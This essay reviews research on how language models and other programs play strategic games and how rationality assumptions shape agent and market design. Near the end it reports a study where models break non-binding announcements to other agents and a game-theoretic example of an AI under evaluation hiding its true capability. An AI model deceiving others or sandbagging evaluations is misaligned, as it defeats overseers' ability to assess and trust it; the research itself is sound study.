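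Against tit for tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, as Gemini tended to do. That earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. GPT-5 Nano plays close to the backward-induction strategy, and against this opponent it earns less than half of what it could.

Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56–59% of last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. A failure of backward induction wouldn't explain this, because defecting in the last round earns more points whatever the opponent does. A player who wants only points just has to notice that no rounds remain. Perhaps the Claude models ignored that and kept reciprocating. Going by the rates in the table, Opus 4.6 would cooperate in about 57% of last rounds if 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, and its actual rate was about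 57%.

Some older models do seem to ignore which round they are in. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 2024, in a game where four players contribute tokens to a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4, so a player loses 0.6 by contributing one. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Yet they didn't contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last.

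Claude may also care about something besides points. It mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning, even in the last round. Suppose its utility is its own points minus β times any lead over the opponent. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5β and cooperating is worth 3, so it cooperates if β is more than 0.4. Against a defector it still defects, because cooperating would earn nothing. This fits how Claude treated cooperators and defectors. A model that maximised this utility would be rational in the thin sense.

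A model may also treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar opponent will choose. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) describes an experiment by Meulemans and colleagues in which AI agents cooperated with similar agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents' predictions of what their counterpart would do changed with the action they were considering. This is a weaker explanation of Claude's behaviour, because Claude's prompts described the opponent only as another player.

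Affonso's data aren't enough to decide between these explanations. A useful test would be to tell the model that only its own points matter. If it still cooperated in the last round, a concern for fairness would be a less convincing explanation. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so on a large scale.

### Choosing a mixture and carrying it out

Affonso also reports that models come close to the equilibrium mixture in matching pennies, but an average can be misleading here. Foster showed this in November 2026 with six recent models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They played Goeree and Holt's version of the game, in which the row player in equilibrium chooses Top half the time, however large the prize for it. With the largest prize, models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95–99.7% of replies, similar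 to the 96% of students who chose it.

As with the students, this can be good play against an opponent who is also out of equilibrium. As the column player, Luna chose Left 23.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. With Goeree and Holt's prizes, a row player facing Luna would earn an average of 105 cents from Top and 71 cents from Bottom.

When the row player's two prizes were equal, the models chose Top about half the time, but they weren't randomising. Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice. It chose Top 50% of the time because Foster had listed each action first equally often.

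Many of the models had worked out the equilibrium. In a sample of replies to the games with unequal prizes, Gemma and Qwen always calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then chose Top because it had to pick something. Choosing a single action is rational if the opponent is playing the equilibrium, because both actions then earn the same on average. But the model tends to choose the same action every time, and an opponent can learn which one.

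Foster tested whether the models could carry out a mixed strategy at all by removing the opponent and telling them to choose a particular letter with a stated probability. They nearly always chose the likelier letter, even when its probability was 2/3.

Showing the models their earlier choices produced a different error. When the two letters were supposed to be equally likely, Gemma chose each letter five times in all 48 of its sequences of ten choices. Fair coin flips would split evenly in about 12 of 48 such sequences.

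Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The errors below are average differences from the correct frequencies, in percentage points. Even perfect randomising would produce errors of 1 to 2.5 points by chance.

| | Error with stated probabilities, no tool | Error with stated probabilities, with tool | How often it used the tool in games with unequal prizes | Error in the game, with tool |
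|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always | 2.2 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| **Nemotron 3.5** | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| **Qwen3.8** | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (largest prize) | 12.0 |
| **Gemma 4** | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

The tool almost eliminated the models' errors in following a given mixture, but they still had to choose the right mixture and decide to use the tool. Gemma used it in 98% of games with equal prizes, where the options should be equally likely, but rarely when one prize was larger. Nemotron usually used it but still chose the wrong probabilities as the column player. An opponent who had studied a sample of the models' replies could have earned 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of them. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

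These are among the most recent results, but Haiku and Flash are their developers' smaller, cheaper models, and larger ones may choose better mixtures. The prizes were also hypothetical, and the prompt didn't include an instruction to maximise earnings.

### Lower guesses against other AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the game of guessing two thirds of the average. In October 2025, each model played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you". These are the median guesses of five of them:

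| | Against people | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **GPT-4o** | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 19 | 8 | 7.75 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5** | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against people. The typical median guess in this group was 20 against people and 0 against other AIs. Twelve of the 21 had a median of 0 against AIs, and the medians of the other nine ranged from 1 to 15.

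In a large group, 20 is the best guess if the others average 30, while 0 makes sense only if everyone else guesses at or very near the equilibrium. So these models play as though they expect people to take about one step of reasoning and AIs to take many more.

Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, in the limited sense that a model adjusts its reasoning to the type of opponent. But a general belief that computers calculate well is enough to lead a player to guess lower against AIs. Similarly, students ended the centipede game earlier against chess players because of what they believed about chess players, and self-awareness isn't needed to explain that.

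The "like you" prompt is a better test, but it made little difference. It lowered the medians of the 21 models by a further 1.15 points on average, though 12 of them were already at 0 and could not go lower. It's also unclear why self-knowledge should lead to a lower guess, since if all the players were copies certain to choose the same number, they would tie whatever that number was.

Kim's wording may have encouraged the models to distinguish between opponents. Each prompt named the opponents and then asked how the model would approach its guess strategically, which suggests to the model that the type of opponent matters. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on such phrasing but didn't test alternatives.

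### Do models overrate people?

Whether 20 is a good guess depends on which people the model is playing against. The students in Nagel's first experiment averaged about 37, which put the target near 25. The winning numbers in the three newspaper contests were between 13 and 17. A guess of 20 is a sensible compromise for a model that could be facing either group.

*Strategizing with AI* (2025) had models repeat classic guessing experiments against opponents of varying sophistication. The models adjusted to their opponents but mostly guessed lower than people had. Teo puts the typical guess at around 18 for the models and 37 for people. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that the models often lose because they play "too smart". That fits a guess of 18 against Nagel's students, but the same guess would have been too high in all three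 newspaper contests.

Shah (2025) reports in *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds* that the models in this study included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models also failed to find the dominant strategy of guessing 0 in the two-player version, where the lower number always wins. Beliefs about people can't explain this failure.

Outside the guessing game, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and other models with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. People also overestimate each other's rationality, and the models' predictions were closer to what people expect of others than to what people do.

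All these models are from 2024 or 2025, and results from one generation may not apply to the next. Earlier models had the opposite problem. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that they took at most one step of reasoning in the guessing game, fewer than people usually take.

### What people expect of AI opponents

People also expect more reasoning from AIs than from each other. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the guessing game in April 2024. The average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

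Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who guessed 0 against the chatbots, six said that the chatbots could reason their way to 0. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, although they would have shared it whichever number they all chose.

Practice may explain some of the change, because the students always played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game was also the first game they played. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant.

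The students who expected 0 were wrong, because both chatbots had chosen 50. ChatGPT explained that 50 was in the middle of the range and likely to be close to the average, which is a poor reason to choose it when the target is two thirds of the average. But the mistake didn't hurt the students, because when two players choose the same number, any lower guess by the third wins. For example, if the guesses are 0, 50 and 50, the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 away from 0 and 27.8 away from 50.

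A student who tried the same thing a year or two later would have faced better players, but still not the ones the 11 students expected. In Kim's experiment, most of the newer models guessed about 20 when told that their opponents were people, and guessed 0 only against other AIs. To predict this, a student would have to consider what the model believes about her, as well as how well it can reason.

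### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

Models may have memorized the answers to well-known games. Several of OpenAI's models had a median guess of exactly 22 against people, which is the level-2 guess and appears throughout the published research. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that when a game's solution is in the training data, a model retrieves it instead of computing it from the payoffs. A model can memorize published results about people in the same way. Whether a model retrieves or computes its answer may not matter for predicting its play in a famous game, but good play from memory doesn't predict how it will play a new one.

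Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026 that suggest models' play depends heavily on memorization. In one, models did much worse when randomly generated payoff tables replaced well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in the payoffs had moved the equilibrium.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed less familiar games to test whether models could respond to an opponent who reasons a known number of steps. In one, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 extra for naming exactly 1 less. A level-0 player names 70, so a level-1 player names 68, a level-2 player names 66, and so on.

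In August 2026, researchers reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, up to level 9, all the models except Sonnet chose the exact best response 71–93% of the time, depending on the game. Sonnet did so 41–54% of the time, but was within one level at least 91% of the time. It usually calculated each step correctly but stopped one step too soon. All four models could evidently reason through many more steps than people usually do.

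The models had more trouble when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 earlier choices. They still scored 81–91% in the game above, but none scored above 2.5% in a bargaining game where each player claims between 1 and 20 points.

The scoring may partly explain this. In the bargaining game, players receive their claims if these add up to 20 or less. Otherwise, the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent should claim 19, but Zhang and Sarkar added random errors to the earlier choices, so even at their least noisy setting it claims 19 only about 41% of the time. They counted 18 as the correct reply. Against an opponent who plays this way, 18 earns an average of 5.9 points and 15 earns 10.5, so a model could be marked wrong for choosing the better claim. In the other game, the errors are much rarer, and a level-1 opponent names 68 about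 96% of the time.

A model that can reason about an opponent may not do so unless told to. Ferraz and colleagues tested four open-weight models in all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and strictly ranks the outcomes. Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen 2.5, all from 2024, behaved roughly like level-1 players, as people did in the same games. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, from 2025, was closer to level 2.

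They also searched the models' internal activity for information about the players' incentives. A simple statistical test could detect which action the payoffs favoured for the model itself, but not for its opponent. The models may have represented the opponent's incentive in a form that the test missed. If they didn't represent it at all, they could hardly have been reasoning about whether the opponent was rational.

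### Do AIs know what to expect of each other?

A model that guesses 0 against other AIs is relying on them to do the same, and in Kim's experiment many didn't. If GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o played each other and each gave its median guess against AIs, the guesses would be 0, 8 and 15, and the target would be about 5.1. Claude would win, and GPT-5 would lose because it expected the others to guess lower than they did.

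Models can also misunderstand each other when they can communicate. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding announcement of what it would do, and then acted.

In one game, players split a restaurant bill, and each announced a cheap or an expensive meal before ordering. Each got 3 points if everyone ordered the cheap meal and 2 if everyone ordered the expensive one, but an individual gained by ordering the expensive meal. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 ordered a different meal from the one it had announced 96.7% of the time, and Llama did so 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.2 usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, so players in its groups earned 2 points each. Llama usually did the reverse, and players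 in its groups earned almost 3.

An agent that knew either model's habit could have predicted that model's orders from its announcements, but the same announcement meant opposite things from the two models. The same model's honesty also varied from game to game. Claude broke its announcements 61.9% of the time in a game where one player has to give up some of its own payoff to prevent a loss for everyone, but never in one where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward.

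Agents sometimes learned to do what they had announced. In the restaurant game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round when playing with copies of itself, but only 6% in the second. In groups that combined different models, however, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. As a result, some models earned more than others from the first round, and the gaps lasted all ten rounds, even though every agent could see what the others had announced and done.

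## How are the assumptions used to design agents and markets for them?

Engineers use the two assumptions to compute strategies, infer what people want, train models to be consistent, and write rules for markets in which programs take part. Few of these uses need common knowledge of rationality. For example, a program that plays poker against one opponent doesn't have to assume that the opponent is rational. A program that cooks with a person needs an accurate model of that person's habits, including bad ones.

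### Strategies that are safe against anyone

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose *s* and *t* are equilibrium strategies for Ann and Bob, and Ann gets *v* on average when they play them. Bob then gets −*v*, and since *t* is his best response to *s*, no other strategy would get him more. So if Ann plays *s*, she gets at least *v* whatever strategy *t′* Bob really plays:

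u(*s*, *t′*) ≥ u(*s*, *t*) = *v*

Nothing here depends on the real Bob being rational, because *t* only describes the worst that a perfect opponent could do to her.

In the earlier penalty kick example, the kicker aims for his stronger side two thirds of the time. If the goalkeeper dives that way, the kicker scores with probability 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.9, or about 77%. If the goalkeeper dives the other way, the kicker scores with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5, also about 77%. This strategy protects him whichever way the goalkeeper dives, but it also limits him to 77% against a goalkeeper who always dives towards the stronger side, when he could score 90% of the time by always aiming for his weaker side.

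Poker programs relied on this guarantee. Many used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against a copy of itself and keeps a running total, at each decision, of how much more it would have won with each alternative action. It then chooses actions in proportion to these totals, ignoring negative ones. If each copy's average regret falls to ε, its average strategy comes within 2ε of the guaranteed payoff. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of this method to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em. Two years later, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four top professionals at the two-player no-limit game.

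### More than two players

The guarantee fails with a third player, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each show a coin, and anyone who shows a different side from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three toss their coins, each averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Carol both show heads out of habit, Ann loses 2 whenever her coin lands tails, an average loss of 1 per round.

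Losing the guarantee doesn't always matter in practice. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without it in 2019. The loss matters more in Diplomacy, where each of the seven players needs allies to make progress. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a Diplomacy program with no human data, and it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with the play of programs that had started from human games.

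Later programs, including Cicero, therefore stayed close to human play. When they planned a move, they gave each action *a* a probability proportional to

h(*a*) × e^(u(*a*)/λ)

where h(*a*) is how often people would choose it, u(*a*) is its expected payoff and λ sets how strongly the program sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second is worth 1 more. With λ at 1, the program chooses the second move 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.2, it does so 94% of the time. Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an anonymous online league.

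### Partners who make mistakes

Believing that a partner is rational can seriously reduce a player's payoff. In an example adapted from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), a program moves left or right, and Ann sees the move before making her own. The table shows the program's payoff.

| | Ann goes left | Ann goes right |
|---|---|---|
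| **Program goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **Program goes right** | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a program goes left or right, and Ann then chooses its payoff, which is 1 or 8 if it went left and 3 or 7 if it went right. If Ann is an opponent who wants the payoff to be low, the program should go right and expect 3, or 7 if she blunders. If she is a partner who gets the same payoff, a program that assumes she is rational goes left for the 8, but a blunder leaves them both with 1. If this partner picks the better of her two moves with probability q, going left is worth 1 + 7q on average and going right is worth 3 + 4q, so the program should go left only if q is more than 2/3.

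Carroll and colleagues tested this idea with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a simple program to imitate them. They then trained one agent to cook with the imitator and others to cook only with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar agents. The agents trained without the imitator did very well with each other but much worse with a second imitator that stood in for a person.

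The difference was smaller with 60 real people. The agent that had trained with the imitator scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best other agent in two, where the imitator was a poor model of how people play. Real people could also adapt to an awkward partner, which the imitator couldn't. The self-trained agents had some odd habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they went round a ring in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

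These agents needed a better model of their partner. A bad model can be worse than none, as when a planning program that relied on an inaccurate one got stuck in loops. Human data may not be the only remedy. Carroll and colleagues thought that training in many different kitchens might recover much of the lost performance. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) supports this idea. Its agents trained with varied partners in varied kitchens and coordinated better than earlier agents in tests that included 73 people.

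A partner can also be rational but want something other than what the agent expects. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners had all made onion soup, the quickest way to score. The agent then ruined the plans of a person who preferred to make tomato soup. To avoid this, an agent has to work out what the person wants.

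### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from what they do, and there are several methods for it. A common one assumes that people make random errors as in a quantal response equilibrium, where better actions are exponentially more likely. If Ann makes tomato soup 73 times out of 100 and onion soup 27 times, and her precision is 1, tomato soup must be worth about 1 unit more to her, because ln(73/27) ≈ 1.

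This method fails when people make regular mistakes. If Ann keeps missing her train because she underestimates how long the walk takes, the program will conclude that she likes missing trains. To correct this, the program would have to infer her errors along with her goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

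They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, which covers her goals, and a planner, which turns any goals into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals. At least three absurd pairs always fit. Ann may have no goals and simply act as she does. She may want to do exactly what she does, and do it perfectly. Or she may want the exact opposite and always choose the worst option. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the program already knows what she would do in every situation. Whatever the program then does on her behalf, it will fall short of the best result under some goals that fit her behaviour, by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

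When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of goals and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Ann's behaviour, and the absurd pairs contain almost nothing else. The sensible account, that she wants to catch trains but misjudges distances, must also distinguish her goals from her errors, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in this account adds hardly any length, so we can't use simplicity even to determine whether Ann likes or dislikes catching trains. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because length depends on the programming language.

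Yet people often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error, and that designers will have to build some of these in. For example, a designer might assume that if Ann curses when she misses her train, she didn't want to miss it. A designer who instead assumes near-perfect rationality is also making an assumption about goals and errors, and will be wrong about what people want wherever their errors are systematic.

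### A penalty for inconsistency

A developer can also make rationality the aim of training. Andrews proposes asking a language model many made-up questions and measuring how far its answers are from any consistent set of beliefs or preferences. The developer would then add that distance to the loss that training minimizes, without anyone having to supply correct answers.

The first penalty is for inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. At those odds, it would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it rains, and 30 cents for one worth 50 cents if it doesn't. It would pay 60 cents and get back 50 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest loss that such bets can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. Here the two tickets' payouts total one dollar, so the penalty is 0.10. It is zero exactly when the model's answers fit some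 probability distribution.

A second penalty applies to spending and equals 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index, so the earlier shopper with an index of 0.8 would have a penalty of 0.2.

The third tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model buys tickets that pay $1 if team A wins and others that pay $1 if team B wins:

| | Price of A | Price of B | A tickets bought | B tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
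| **Monday** | 2 tokens | 1 token | 4 | 3 |
| **Tuesday** | 1 token | 2 tokens | 30 | 40 |

These choices pass the revealed-preference test, because the model had 11 tokens on Monday and 110 on Tuesday, so it couldn't have afforded Tuesday's tickets on Monday. But a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would buy more of the more expensive ticket only if it thought that team at least twice as likely to win. That team was A on Monday and B on Tuesday, so the choices imply contradictory beliefs. The contradiction arises because the model bought more of the expensive ticket each day, 4 against 3 on Monday and 40 against 30 on Tuesday. If we count a holding as larger only when it would still be larger after being multiplied by a fraction *e*, the contradiction disappears at *e* = 0.75, so the penalty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

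Andrews's paper proposes the penalties but doesn't report a training run. The penalties treat all goals alike, so a shopping agent that always chose whatever earned its developer the most commission could avoid all of them. Andrews therefore wants them to supplement other training methods.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that such a penalty may interfere with training in unexpected ways, and that its size depends on an efficiency index whose reliability is in doubt. They put the consistency into the training data instead. They trained Chronos-2, an Amazon forecasting model, on generated purchases by 50,000 imaginary consumers, each consistent with some utility function. When the model predicted the choices of 154 real people, this training reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over longer periods. Only 20 of the 154 people passed the revealed-preference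 test, so assuming consistency improved the predictions even though the assumption was false of most of these people. Part of the gain may come simply from learning how budgets work.

### Auctions where honesty is the best bid

If programs are more rational than people, rules that economists designed for rational participants should work better with programs. Parkes and Wellman expected this in 2015. A good test case is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

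Suppose a painting is worth $30 to Ann. Bidding $27 instead of $30 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $27 and $30, and then she misses a bargain. Bidding $33 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $33, and then she overpays. So she should bid $30 whatever she believes about the other bidders, and this conclusion requires the first assumption but not the second.

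Small changes to the rules remove this advantage. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) notes that this happens when advertisers bid for several positions on a page and each pays the next bid down. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second 90, a click is worth $10 to Ann, and her rivals bid $8 and $2. If she bids honestly, she gets the top position at $8 a click and makes 100 × $2 = $200. If she bids $5, she gets the second position at $2 a click and makes 90 × $8 = $720.

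In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a bidder's best bid depends on beliefs about rivals even when there is only one item. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything up to $49, the equilibrium is for each to bid two thirds of their value. If the item is worth $45 to Ann, her equilibrium bid is $30. But if her two rivals bid only half their values, neither will bid above $24.50, so she should bid just over that.

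*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares five language models with people in several kinds of auction. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published summaries.

| | Second-price | First-price | First-price, same value for all |
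|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 5.6 | 24.8 | 47.6 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 3.0 | 27.1 | 59.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 8.7 | 27.6 | 60.0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 9.7 | 24.1 | 54.1 |
| **Llama 3 (8B)** | 54.9 | 38.2 | 53.7 |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, fits Parkes and Wellman's expectation in the first two columns. It does less well in the last column, where the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, so a good bidder has to allow for the fact that winning probably means the others' estimates were lower.

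In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found a likely reason for the models' low bids in the short plans they wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid, as in a first-price auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price ones.

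Zhu and colleagues then changed how they presented the second-price auction to four older models. In one version, the price rises steadily and each bidder decides whether to stay in. A bidder who stays while the price is below their value can't lose money, and one who leaves earns nothing, so a bidder can see the right choice without considering what others might do. Google's Gemma 3 had bid an average of $5.30 too low, and this version reduced the error to $0.30. However, when Shah and colleagues ran a rising-price auction with GPT-5-mini, the model stated the correct strategy but never completed the steps, so it made no usable bids.

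The wording of the instructions also mattered. Telling the models that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced their average error from $3.20 to $1.95, although none of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated the point. Asking them to think about their opponents raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71. A user who asks her agent to be careful could therefore make it bid worse. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 already bid close to their true values, so they needed little help.

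### High prices without an agreement

Programs that set prices can cause a different problem for a market's designer. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, mentions the best-known result, from Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020): independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning. After each round, a seller updates its estimate of what price *a* is worth in situation *x*:

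Q(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × Q(*x*, *a*) + α × (profit + γ × the best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and γ is the weight on future profit. The situation consists only of the prices all sellers charged in the last round. The formula contains no model of the rival, so it does not assume the rival is rational. Yet when Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

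Rational sellers could also keep prices high. Undercutting, like defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, earns more for one round, but if low prices follow, sellers who care enough about later rounds do better by not undercutting. A regulator who expects the equilibrium of a single round will therefore predict low prices, and can be wrong whether the sellers reason or merely learn. Competition law also mainly targets agreements, and these programs make none. But the simulated sellers typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high, which is slow for a real market.

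The rules of a marketplace also affect language-model agents. In Shah and colleagues' imitation of eBay, GPT-4o placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% when a late bid extended it. People on real auction sites show the same pattern. Other behaviour is harder to predict from incentives. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, where some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shoppers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a seller gained far more by answering quickly than by improving its offer. The designer of such a market could shuffle the offers or hold them until all have arrived, though standard theory gives no reason for either precaution.

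### An AI that misunderstands its test

Designers of markets and tests usually assume that participants know which game they are playing, or at least that their beliefs differ only because they have different information. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this common-prior assumption and gives the example of an AI system under evaluation.

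The system has a 10% chance of being highly capable, and it can display either high or low capability. A human evaluator can see its true capability and wants to know whether it is honest. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. But it wrongly believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities, that she can't see its true capability, and that she gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a capable one. It also believes that all this is common knowledge.

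The system and the evaluator could not have reached these beliefs from a common prior. The system is certain that the false game is the real one, so a shared prior would have to give the true game zero probability, but the evaluator is certain that the true game is the real one.

Nash equilibrium requires the evaluator's strategy to be a best response only in the game she believes in, so it allows her to act at random in the game the system imagines. The system would then expect irrational behaviour from someone it believes to be rational. Foxabbott and colleagues instead assume that beliefs about beliefs stop at some level. They work out the best response at that level, then the best response to that, and so on up to the real players.

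Suppose that at the lowest level the system always displays low capability. In the imagined game, the evaluator would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying it, so she would. The system's best response is to display low capability even when it is highly capable. The real evaluator can see this and refuses to deploy a capable system that hides its ability. That system gets −1 and she gets 0, whereas each would have got 1 if the system had been honest.

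The method resembles the level-k model, except that the players can also disagree about the rules. An evaluator using it would need to know what the system believes about the test, but a system that hides its abilities may also hide its beliefs.
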